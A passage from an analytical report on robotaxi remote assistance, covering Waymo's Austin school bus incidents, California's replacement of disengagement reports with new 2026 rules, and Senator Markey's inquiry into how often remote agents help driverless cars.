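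Remote agents also have no documented part in the construction-zone incidents behind California's ban on Waymo freeway driving, in force since November 11, 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) does not mention remote agents among the state's reasons for the ban. Waymo's filing with NHTSA on similar incidents in the spring, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes those incidents to the ADS.

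### What a car can check

The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would not follow unsafe advice, but his office thinks the Austin case puts that assurance in doubt. Waymo said that the ADS "can" reject a suggestion, which is true even if the ADS sometimes fails to reject a bad one. Zoox made a much stronger promise that no car could keep in every case, saying its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

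A car can check whether there are cyclists in a proposed path, but it has little evidence for checking the answer to a question it could not settle itself. If an ADS rejected every answer that conflicted with its own best estimate, requesting help would be pointless. Any company's cars will therefore act on some wrong answers as long as the answers have any influence.

Waymo notes in its recall filing that a car passing a stopped school bus can still detect pedestrians and avoid collisions, so the ADS still offered some protection after the agent's mistake. This lowers the risk, but the law requires drivers to stop even when they see nobody, because a child can step out from in front of the bus too late for anyone to brake. A car that passes the bus and relies on detecting the child loses the safety margin that stopping provides.

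### How much weight one "No" deserves

A car need not choose between obeying an answer and ignoring it. It can combine the answer with its own estimate, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let *p* be the ADS's estimate, before it asks, of the chance that the bus's signals are active, and let *e* be the share of such questions that agents get wrong. If agents are equally likely to err in either direction, then:

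chance that the signals are active after a "No" = p × e ÷ (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e))

Suppose agents get 2 percent of these questions wrong. (Waymo has not published a figure.)

| ADS's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 percent | 0.04 percent |
| 90 percent | 16 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 99 percent | 67 percent | 4 percent |

If the ADS was already fairly sure that the signals were on, one "No" from a person who is right 98 percent of the time leaves a substantial chance that they are on.

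If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about 0.1 percent. In the table, the chance falls that low only when an estimate of 50 percent is followed by two "No"s. A company could therefore require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, but let one agent tell it to stay. Questions about school buses are presumably a small part of the total, so this would add little work.

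However, the second opinion would help less than the table suggests, because two agents watching the same video are not independent. If a passing van hides the stop arm from one, it may hide it from the other.

Other remedies would not depend on a second agent. Waymo could split the question in two, so that an agent who thought the vehicle was not a school bus would have to say so, and the ADS could compare that answer with its own classification. The car could also wait, since a bus picking up children usually leaves fairly soon, and the car would then no longer need an answer. Waiting can cause problems, as it did at the dark junctions in San Francisco, but the traffic around a loading school bus should be stopped too.

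A signal from the bus itself would provide evidence independent of the cameras and the agent. School Bus Fleet describes a product from the company HAAS Alert that lets school buses send alerts to approaching drivers. A driverless car could use the same kind of message, but only where school districts had installed the equipment.

Waymo has not made public how its ADS combines an agent's answer with its own estimate. In Austin, a single "No" from an agent was enough to get the car moving.

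### Waymo's reply

When the NTSB opened its investigation in January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). After the March report, a spokesperson told the Austin television station KXAN that Waymo would remain "a committed and collaborative party" to the investigation.

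The comparison with human drivers has some merit. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12 were ordinary passenger vehicles, and Austin's school district has reported thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped school bus, and neither the district nor Waymo appears to have published that number.

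Waymo was also testing its cars with the district's buses to study the lighting patterns on their stop arms. It had begun such tests by December and they did not prevent the January incident, but they may since have helped the ADS recognize active signals without remote assistance. The company appears not to have announced any change in how agents handle requests about school buses.

St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that by November, Waymo was saying it had received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The 2025 recall began with one such case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring.

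The January mistake came to light in an unusual way, through cameras on Austin's school buses that record passing traffic and a district that reports violations to the police. If an agent misinforms a car about which lane is closed by cones, there may be no record outside the company. One documented mistake is therefore almost no help in estimating how often agents make them.

### What experiments have measured

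Researchers have tested people at similar work, but have mostly measured speed, workload and preference rather than wrong answers. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through roadworks. Between one and four cars requested help at once, and the participant had 120 seconds to get them all through. Each person tried three methods: choosing among paths the system offered, placing points for the car to follow, and drawing a path by dragging the mouse. Each handled 30 requests, for 690 in total.

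Participants could manage several cars at once, but they performed worse when they did. Pilot tests had already shown that managing four cars was highly demanding. Participants preferred choosing among offered paths and resolved the fewest requests when they dragged out a path themselves, so the tool's design matters as well as the number of requests.

Colley and colleagues' simulated cars followed whatever path they received. They avoided collisions but did not check whether the path would get them out of the roadworks. This left the person responsible for giving correct instructions, the same division of labor that failed in Austin.

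The experiment overstates the pressure on a trained agent in some ways. The participants were newcomers, and Waymo matches each request to a free agent instead of giving one person four at once. But the experiment left out signal delay, which made the task easier. In an earlier project that Colley and colleagues describe, 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and had to step in five times. They complained of too little information and wanted to see all the way around the vehicle.

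A study of a prototype workstation, *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023), varied mental load more directly. Participants handled requests while doing a memory test in which they compared each item with one from a few steps earlier. The extra load made them slower to finish tasks but not slower to react to requests. The tasks were simple and well practiced, and the researchers expected more complex ones to increase the workload.

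If this holds in real centers, reaction time is a poor warning sign of overworked agents. Cruise's claim that agents answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds could have stayed true while agents struggled with the requests they had opened. An agent under pressure to finish quickly might also keep handling time down but make more mistakes. The study's result on speed does not establish that, but it is a reason to measure accuracy separately.

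Remote agents also have to make sense of a scene they have just joined. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which means noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight videos of driving on four types of road. When each video stopped, the participants described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers wanted to catalog what people notice without prompting, and ten participants are enough for that but not for estimating an error rate. The Austin agent instead had to answer a narrow question about one vehicle. Such a question may direct attention to the right object, but it also discourages looking at anything else.

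Too little work could also be a problem. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a research review, warns that overload can harm performance but that an agent who gets few requests in a shift may become less vigilant. It presents the second risk as a theoretical possibility, not a measured effect. It also notes that interrupting an agent with a new request during another adds to the workload, so workload depends partly on how a company assigns requests.

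### Why more agents may not mean better answers

In the imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars, 22 agents handle 2,000 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, and about 15 percent of requests have to wait. If the company pressed its agents to handle each request in 20 seconds, the Erlang C formula shows that 16 agents would be enough to cut the share that waits to about 12 percent. The on-duty ratio would rise from 45 cars per agent to about 62.

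If the hurry raised the share of wrong answers from one in 1,000 to one in 500, the fleet would receive four wrong answers an hour instead of two. The change would not appear in the staffing or waiting figures, and an outsider might take the higher ratio as a sign that the cars had become more independent.

Hiring more agents might not solve the problem either. If the company brought back the six agents but kept the 20-second target, agents would have more idle time between requests but no more time to look at each scene. A low number of cars per agent can mean that agents work carefully, that they are bored, or that the cars need a lot of help.

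A company could measure accuracy by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' ordinary work. To show with 95 percent confidence that agents err less than once in 1,000 requests, it would need about 3,000 test answers with no mistakes. If the imaginary fleet ran around the clock, one test for every 480 real requests would supply that many in a month. The company would need separate tests for school buses, because agents could do very well on cones and cabin checks and still miss a stop arm.

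## California's disengagement reports and the rules that replaced them

For more than a decade, the main public record of how often self-driving cars needed human help was the disengagement reports that companies filed with the California DMV. These reports counted takeovers by test drivers inside the cars but left out help from remote agents. In 2026 the state replaced them with reports that cover much more of the driving but still omit requests for remote help. Regulators also do not appear to require accuracy tests for remote agents.

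### What counted as a disengagement

According to a news article on the 2018 reports, *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018*, the law defined a disengagement as a "deactivation of the autonomous mode" that happened either because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over.

In both cases the car had to leave autonomous mode. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier version of the state's rules, defined that mode as one in which technology performs the dynamic driving task, "with or without a natural person actively supervising". A remote agent's advice does not end autonomous mode, so a test car could have requested help every mile and had no disengagements that year.

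According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), every company with a testing permit had to file a disengagement report each year starting in 2014, whether or not its test cars had a driver. The last reports covered December 1, 2024, to November 30, 2025. They excluded simulation, private roads, driving in other states and systems below Level 3.

They also excluded all driving under deployment permits, which companies need to operate outside the testing program. This was by far the largest gap. All permit holders together logged just over 9 million test miles in the final year. Waymo's service drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard says was nearly double the figure a year earlier. That implies about 17 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 alone, nearly twice the test miles all permit holders reported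 for the full year.

### Miles per disengagement

Most people who used the reports divided a company's test miles by its disengagements. Nuro, which supplies the driving technology for robotaxis that Uber plans to offer, drove 157,561 test miles in 2025 and had 244 disengagements, or one every 646 miles. In 2024 it averaged one every 2,044 miles.

*New CA DMV Numbers*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, compared this with nearly 20,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox, which had driven millions of test miles. Those rates equal about 50 disengagements per million miles for Waymo and 17 for Zoox. The group was criticizing an Uber ballot measure that would limit the company's liability. Its headline said Nuro's cars "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention, which treats an average as a maximum. If disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches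 between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

The fall in Nuro's figure is still too large to be chance. It dropped by more than two-thirds, while random variation with 244 events would move it by about 13 percent either way. The figure alone can't show whether what changed was the software, the vehicle, the roads or the way test drivers did their job.

Chance affects the average distance between disengagements much more when a company reports few of them. In 2020, Waymo averaged about 29,945 miles between disengagements and Cruise averaged 28,520. Waymo's figure came from 21 disengagements, which implies about 629,000 test miles. Its underlying average could plausibly have been between 20,000 and 48,000 miles, so the reports were not good grounds for ranking Waymo above Cruise.

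Waymo's figure then fell by about a third between 2020 and 2025, while the company was building the largest driverless taxi service in the country. Once a company trusts its cars on certain streets, it moves that driving to a deployment permit, and those miles no longer appear in the reports. The remaining miles may mostly involve new software, new vehicles and unfamiliar places, where a test driver has more reason to take over. The drop therefore probably does not mean that Waymo's software became worse.

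### One car with very different scores

The companies also tested in different conditions. Suppose a car drives 10,000 test miles. It gets into an awkward situation every 50 miles if it drives downtown, or 200 times in all, compared with every 500 miles, or 20 times, on quiet suburban roads. In both places, one in 20 of these situations would end in a crash if nobody took over.

A cautious test driver might take over in half of the awkward situations and a permissive one in a tenth, though both catch all the dangerous ones. The company can report every takeover because the driver acted out of concern for safety. Alternatively, it can replay each takeover in simulation and report only those that prevented a crash, reasoning that safety "required" the driver to act only in those cases.

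| Roads and test driver | Miles per disengagement if every takeover counts | Miles per disengagement if only prevented crashes count |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown, cautious | 100 | 1,000 |
| Downtown, permissive | 500 | 1,000 |
| Suburbs, cautious | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Suburbs, permissive | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The same car with the same software can score anywhere from 100 to 10,000, a hundredfold range, depending on how the company tests it and reports disengagements. Zoox's 2025 figure was about 93 times Nuro's, so differences in testing and reporting could in principle explain the whole gap. They probably don't, but readers can't tell from the two figures how much of the gap is due to software quality. The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

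Counting only disengagements that prevented a crash removes the effect of the driver's temperament, but the score then depends on a simulation the company runs itself. The method also doesn't adjust for the difference between driving downtown and in the suburbs.

The first column also rewards the wrong behavior. A company could improve its score by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous, or by testing in easy suburbs. A company that used its test miles to look for weaknesses in its system would score worse.

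The companies themselves objected that test drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons unrelated to any failure. They told the DMV that disengagements were less connected to safety than other measures, and that reporting them all was a burden. The companies had an interest in publishing fewer unflattering numbers, but the example suggests they were right about the measure's defects.

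The case for keeping the reports was that the public had little other information about self-driving cars. Hawkins wrote in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* (2020) that they were a reminder of how few ways there were to measure the success of self-driving cars. The article on the 2018 reports warned that companies had a lot of leeway in what they reported, but called the reports the public's best view of an opaque process.

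This defense has some merit, because even a biased measure can show a change within one company if its methods and roads stay roughly the same. Nuro's drop is a good reason to ask the company what happened. The reports also described where and under what conditions each disengagement occurred, which was useful to readers who did more than calculate a disengagement rate.

### Thirty interventions a day

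In 2021 Reuters published an account from a former Waymo operator who had intervened about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all its California testing in 2020.

Even under generous assumptions, the gap between actual and reported interventions is large. If a test driver covered 100 miles in a shift, Waymo's 629,000 miles would have taken about 6,300 shifts. At 30 interventions a shift, its drivers would have intervened about 189,000 times, and the company would have reported about one in 9,000.

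Waymo may have assigned the operator to unusually difficult routes or early versions of the software, which could explain some of the difference. Any shifts outside California or the reporting year would also not have counted.

The legal definition probably explains more. Drivers sometimes take over when safety does not require it, such as to let a delivery van out or to end a shift. A company that applied the definition narrowly could leave nearly all its takeovers out of its reports without breaking the rule. It could leave out still more by replaying takeovers in simulation. The DMV evidently thought this was a problem, because the 2026 rules require companies to report system failures during testing regardless of the simulated outcome.

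The account suggests that the figure of 29,945 miles described how often Waymo judged a takeover necessary for safety, which is very different from how often a person took over. The account does not establish that Waymo's report was false.

When a car has no test driver, some situations that would have prompted a takeover presumably prompt a request to a remote agent instead. Thirty interventions in 100 miles is about one every three miles, close to the rate at which Cruise's driverless cars opened remote assistance sessions in 2023. California's disengagement reports counted only a few of the takeovers and none of the remote assistance requests.

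### Why the state gave up the measure

The California DMV proposed new rules in April 2025. Companies collectively opposed an expansion of disengagement reporting, and the department dropped disengagement reporting altogether. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", since they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The department adopted the replacement the companies preferred, which counts only takeovers that follow a system failure.

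The new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. A California State Assembly (2026) background paper for a hearing that June called them the most significant change since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

The DMV identified the problem correctly, but its new rule still leaves companies to separate routine takeovers from the rest, as the old one did. It could instead have required them to report every takeover with its reason and the type of road, so that readers could separate out the routine ones themselves. That would have created more work for the companies and led to more misleading headlines.

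### System failures

California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, requires a company to report each case in which a test driver took over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This new category consists of malfunctions, in the ADS or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevent the ADS from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis.

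If a test car misreads a row of cones and its driver takes over, the company could argue that there was no malfunction "on a sustained basis", because nothing broke and the ADS may drive well a minute later. But the definition includes merely degraded performance, and the form lets companies select construction, weather and other road users as causes, which would make little sense if only broken hardware and crashed software counted. A company with a year like Nuro's could report 244 system failures or a handful, depending on how it reads the definition.

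The new reports do have better information about each event. They give the time, the location to within about 11 meters, and a description that a person without technical training can understand. They also arrive monthly instead of yearly.

A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat generates none of these reports, because nobody is in the car to take over. For commercial services, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the system failure measure to Level 3 cars, which rely on a person in the driver's seat, and a different measure to Level 4 cars.

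### Vehicle immobilizations

A vehicle immobilization is "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" by a car operating without a driver. A stop counts only if the car cannot continue driving and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, at the scene or remotely.

The California DMV requires companies to report how many minutes a stuck car stayed in place and how it was moved. They must also say whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on rail tracks. Companies must also report whether several of their cars were stuck within 50 meters of one another, as happened in the San Francisco power cut. Such reports would have given the city the obstruction times that Waymo withheld, but only for cars that someone had to drive or tow away.

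That leaves out nearly all the long stops during the power cut, because most of the cars eventually drove on by themselves. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes until a remote agent answered would not have counted.

The definition therefore counts remote assistance only when it fails. Companies must state whether a remote agent tried to move the car before someone drove or towed it, so the reports may show how often remote help is not enough. One of the listed outcomes is that a remote agent's command moved the car, which seems to contradict the definition. The DMV may have meant commands that come close to driving, such as Waymo's 2 mph prompt. If some companies also used that option for ordinary advice, their totals would be much higher and hard to compare with other companies' totals.

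| Report | During testing | In commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly, for takeovers by a test driver | Quarterly, for takeovers by a person in the driver's seat |
| Vehicle immobilizations | Monthly, for cars without a driver | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Collisions | On the federal schedule | On the federal schedule |

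Collision reporting began immediately. According to the California DMV's *Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports began on August 26, 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Companies must send these reports to the DMV, but the reporting sections of the rules do not require the DMV to publish them.

Adding commercial miles is a substantial improvement, because dividing them by immobilizations gives a rate for the driving that the old reports left out. The hard-braking reports also leave less room for interpretation, because instruments can measure whether an event qualifies. The car must brake at more than 5 meters per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. It must also slow by at least 3 meters per second, or about 7 miles an hour. The rate of these events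 will still depend on where the company tests.

### What California requires of remote agents

The earlier rules had one remote role, the "remote operator". According to the California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft that shows the old and new wording together, this person monitored the car, could talk to its passengers and might also be able to drive it. The new rules separate remote drivers (section 227.38) from "remote assistants" (section 227.40), the state's term for remote agents. Section 228.06 applies both sets of requirements to commercial services.

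| | Remote driver | Remote agent |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driver's license | Valid for the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drunk-driving conviction in ten years | No state standard |
| Training | Certification for each type of driving task | Certification for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must assess and reduce the risk | No specific rule |

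The California DMV originally proposed permits for agents too. It dropped the idea after companies pointed out that agents do not perform the dynamic driving task. The DMV added that agents often join and leave companies, so individual permits would be an unnecessary burden.

This reasoning is sound about who drives, but an agent with a perfect driving record can still misread a school bus. Certifying agents by type of request, as Waymo already did, is probably the more relevant safeguard. The state requires training and an assessment but does not set a pass mark, a limit on errors or a schedule for retesting. Section 227.40 requires companies to record where an agent's license was issued, but does not require it to be from California or even the United States, so the rule apparently allows Waymo's centers in the Philippines.

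Whether a worker assists or drives now affects permit requirements and the driving-record standard. Tesla would need permits to use its direct control for driverless cars in California. Waymo's prompt would require them only if the person giving it performs part of the dynamic driving task. A company can avoid the permits and the stricter driving-record standard by designing its tools so that the ADS always does the driving. That incentive is sensible if the ADS does always drive, but it also gives companies a reason to describe borderline tools as assistance.

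Agents must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its path and keep it there. The definition of their role is worded less strongly. A draft would have let an agent "provide a command" to reach a minimal risk condition, but in the final text the agent "alerts" the ADS to the need for one. This change follows J3016, the SAE standard. Agents can still stop the car, however, so in this respect at least, their instructions are more than advice that the ADS may reject.

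### The 30-second emergency line

From July 1, 2026, companies seeking to test or run driverless cars must certify that they have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. Someone who understands the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. An official standing beside a car must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through the car's two-way audio system.

During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers made only 31 calls to Waymo's hotline over about five hours. By the Erlang C formula, three people with no other duties could have answered about 98 percent of them immediately, even if each call had taken five minutes, which was the average including time on hold. Real calls would have bunched up more than the formula assumes, but a few extra staff would have covered that. The new standard should therefore be cheap to meet if a company keeps hotline staff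 separate from the agents who answer the cars, so that a surge in vehicle requests does not also slow the hotline.

A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still need 40 minutes to get a field crew to a stuck car. The DMV had considered making companies disclose how many people they employ to retrieve cars, where those people are and how quickly they respond. It dropped the requirement because companies said the information changes with their operations. That information would matter more to an ambulance crew behind a stuck robotaxi than how quickly the company answers the phone.

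Officials can also send a message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This could have helped at the Chinatown fire during the power cut. It works best for cars that have not yet arrived, since the company's instruction alone cannot move a car that is already stopped at a dark junction and waiting for an agent.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) warns that a company can lose part or all of its permit for violating a closure. But the regular reports do not include how long the company took to answer the phone or redirect its cars, so the DMV will have to rely on cities, investigations or the companies themselves to learn about slow responses.

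### No request rates or staffing ratios

Companies do not have to include a request rate, an assisted-time share, an on-duty ratio or a headcount ratio in any of their regular reports. They also do not have to tell the DMV how many requests their cars sent, how many their agents answered or how many of the answers were wrong.

Under section 227.40, a company must describe how it assigns requests and how it determines the number of agents it needs at a given time. The method for setting that number could be a formula or a staffing policy, and the section does not require the company to report the number itself. The DMV can check whether the method is reasonable, but it can't tell from the description whether enough agents were working on a particular day.

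Applications must also include a safety case, which describes what triggers a request and gives the response times and the average and maximum latency. Senator Markey had sought the maximum from the companies and mostly did not get it. Companies supply this information when they apply for a permit or change an important part of their operations, not every month. A company could double its fleet on the same streets without a new application. The DMV also abandoned a proposal to require companies to update the safety case within ten business days of a material change.

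The federal exemption for Zoox's demonstration rides did require a running count, but only for a fleet of about 50 cars.

After an incident, the DMV can also request video, the software version and an account of the causes, which could include what an agent saw and answered. It can restrict a company without suspending its permit by limiting its fleet size, hours or roads. It used this kind of power to ban Waymo from freeways in November 2026. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard".

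The state also lets police officers issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer asks for priority. If a car in California passed a loading school bus because an agent answered "No", an officer who saw it could report the violation. The notice must record the time, the place, the license plate and whether the ADS was engaged, but the officer cannot know that a remote agent was involved.

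### What crash reports and the utilities commission add

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. California now requires the full federal report for every such crash in the state, and will keep the requirement even if NHTSA ends its own.

The reports cover crashes regardless of fault. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13949* (2026) describes a Waymo car parked at a curb in Daly City, with its ADS engaged, that was in a collision involving the SUV parked behind it after a pickup truck approached the SUV from the rear. The company's narrative explains why the car was probably not at fault, which a count of crashes would not. The public copy omits the day and the street.

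Crash reports can reveal an agent's mistake only if it leads to a crash, so the Austin school bus case would not have produced a report. They may also miss what happened after the crash. California's data storage provision requires cars to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision but sets no minimum for the time afterward. In the Cruise collision, the most important dispute was about the seconds after the impact.

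The CPUC collects the state's only regular figures on long stops, but the analysis *Only 54% of miles traveled by Waymos in California have a passenger* describes the public versions as highly redacted because of the companies' confidentiality claims. Those versions still show total trips, passengers and miles, and they divide the miles by whether a car was waiting for a ride request, driving to a pickup or carrying someone.

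| Waymo event in California | Kind of driving | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Long stop with remote assistance, third quarter of 2026 | Commercial service | 206 |
| Disengagement, 2025 | Testing | Nearly 20,000 |
| Collision, however minor, third quarter of 2026 | Commercial service | About 166,000 |

Waymo's test cars covered 20,000 miles between disengagements, a distance in which its cars in commercial service make nearly 100 long stops. That figure is therefore about 100 times too high as an estimate of how far a Waymo car could go without human help, even before counting the shorter exchanges with agents.

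The commission's figures also show that safety and the need for help can change separately. According to Hubbard, Waymo's collisions fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, although its cars drove 18 percent more miles, so collisions per mile fell by about 40 percent. Long stops per mile did not change. A drop in crashes is therefore weak evidence that the cars are requesting help less often.

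## The 2026 Senate inquiry: should request rates be public?

California's regulators do not collect request rates, so on February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to request them. He asked how often cars open remote assistance sessions and what share of sessions "result in human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan". He also asked about the agents' locations, driver's licenses and sobriety, and the security of their connection to the cars.

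The Senate Commerce Committee, on which Markey sits, held a hearing on self-driving cars the next day. Markey questioned Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who revealed that some of the company's agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Aurora and Waymo answered the letters on February 17, four other companies on March 3, and Tesla on March 26. Markey's office published its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, on March 31. The report's main finding was that none of the seven companies had disclosed how often remote agents help their cars.

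The companies avoided the question in different ways. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential. Interiano wrote for Aurora that the frequency "varies". Tesla skipped the question and said that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Nuro said that details could expose proprietary information or create security vulnerabilities. Motional and Zoox gave neither a rate nor a specific reason for omitting it.

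### What the companies did disclose

The companies were more open about where their agents work and what licenses they hold. Most also gave a latency figure, either in their letters or in later correspondence with Senator Edward J. Markey's office.

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds | Where agents work | Driver's license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
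| May Mobility | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | Michigan | US |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | Nevada | US, except for a few agents with a physical disability |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | US |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 abroad (medians) | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Philippine for agents there |
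| Zoox | Worst case 333 | United States | US |

Markey's office concluded from the spread in latency that each company was setting its own safety threshold. That may be true, but the figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Comparing Zoox's worst case with Waymo's median shows little, and Motional's latencies in the two directions differ by more than most of the companies differ from each other. Comparisons within a company are more reliable. Waymo's signals take 100 milliseconds longer to or from the Philippines than within the United States, and May Mobility's worst-case latency is more than three times its usual latency.

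The report from Markey's office used the study of 300-millisecond delays cited in his letter to make a stronger claim, that such latency can make remote driving "dangerous". The report acknowledged that no research or federal standard had identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

Such a delay matters far less when a stationary car is waiting for advice than when someone is driving it remotely, although the scene around the car may change. Suppose the signals take half a second and the agent takes ten seconds to look and answer. A cyclist riding at 12 miles an hour covers 9 feet in that half second and 176 feet in the ten seconds. The advice is out of date mostly because of the agent's response time, so the car has to check its path again before moving, even if the network is fast.

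Tesla gave no figure for latency, though latency matters most for Tesla because its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Aurora gave no figure either, but this matters less because nobody can drive its trucks remotely.

Markey asked how long it takes for a person to begin dealing with a car's request, and how long the car then takes to act on that person's input. These times are more useful than network latency, but Waymo gave exact figures only for the latency. The report then compared the companies' network figures, which have little bearing on how long a car blocks a lane.

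The replies also differ in ways that the report's five findings leave out. Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, though the company trains its staff to manage fatigue and lets them report it without punishment. May Mobility's agents work less than eight hours and get a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Tesla and Waymo randomly test agents for drugs and alcohol, whereas Aurora described testing applicants and then only agents whom a manager suspects. A tired agent can misread a scene even with a perfect connection, so shift lengths may matter more than a 100-millisecond difference in latency.

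### The case for disclosure

Markey's premise is that the public should be able to judge how autonomous the cars are, because the companies promote them as a way to eliminate human error. None of the companies disputed this directly. Waymo instead emphasized safety in its reply, saying that over the first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

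A passenger deciding whether to ride should care more about the crash rate than the request rate. But the crash rate doesn't measure how much the service depends on people in remote centers. A city planning for an earthquake also needs to know that, as San Francisco learned during the power cut.

The next premise is that request rates bear on the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo objects that the raw count is immaterial because its cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a good reason not to judge a car by its requests alone, but it doesn't justify withholding how often humans answer them. Markey had asked about human input as well as sessions.

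A count of the requests that remote staff answer would show how much a robotaxi service relies on people, though it wouldn't affect whether a car is Level 4. When a company calls its cars "fully autonomous", many readers will assume that the service relies on people very little, and they currently have no way to check.

Markey's argument also holds only if no other published statistic shows how often cars request help. Crash reports measure safety, and California's new immobilization reports mostly cover cases in which remote help failed. The long stops that companies report to the CPUC come closer, but they cover only California and leave out requests where the answer gets the car moving within two minutes. Waymo's staffing of 70 agents for 3,000 cars isn't enough to work out the rate either, because those agents could be answering a request every few miles or every hundred miles.

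The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey introduced five days before he sent the letters, would add national data by requiring companies to report their mileage, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries to NHTSA (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Stoppages are arguably a better measure than request rates for people stuck behind the cars, and outsiders can sometimes verify them. But in stoppage data, a car that received ten quick answers on a trip and never stopped would look the same as one that received none. The premise therefore holds now and would largely hold if the bill passed.

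This is a good argument for publishing some measure of human help, but it doesn't establish that the measure should be sessions per mile, or that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks for the companies.

### Could the companies use one definition?

May Mobility objected in its reply that without standardization, the companies' numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". That was a fair objection to the question Markey asked. He let companies choose between sessions per mile and sessions per trip and didn't define a session, so each of the seven companies could have counted something different.

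But this is an argument for a standard definition, and the industry has already agreed on definitions of remote assistance through the AVSC. A standard could count only requests that a person answered and that changed the car's plan. This would meet Waymo's objection by excluding every request that the ADS resolved alone.

Suppose the imaginary fleet of 1,000 cars averages 15 miles an hour and sends 2,000 requests an hour. The cars resolve 1,600 themselves and people answer the other 400. In 240 of those, the car has already proceeded and the answer only confirms its plan. In 100, the car waits for a person to approve its plan, and in 60, the person changes the plan.

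| What the company counts | Events per hour | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2,000 | 7.5 |
| All answers | 400 | 37.5 |
| Answers that the car waited for or that changed its plan | 160 | 94 |
| Answers that changed its plan | 60 | 250 |

Counting only the requests in which an agent changed the car's plan gives the lowest figure, but it leaves out cases where the car had to wait for approval. During the San Francisco power cut, an agent who approved a crossing didn't change the car's plan, but the car waited at the junction until the approval came. A company could also lower this count by having its cars propose a plan with every request, as Motional's already do, because agents would then approve plans more often and suggest them less.

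Including the answers that a car waited for would fix both problems. It would also be easier to apply than a rule based on whether the car "needed" help, which Waymo told the CPUC it can't always determine without an expert's review. Waymo already logs every interaction and tracks requests by city and time of day, so this should take little extra work.

Request rates for a downtown taxi and a suburban shuttle still wouldn't be comparable under a common definition. Companies would have to report rates separately by city and road type, or readers would repeat the mistakes they made with disengagements. Even then, the figures would be more useful for tracking one company over time than for ranking all seven.

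### Trade secrets and confidential reports

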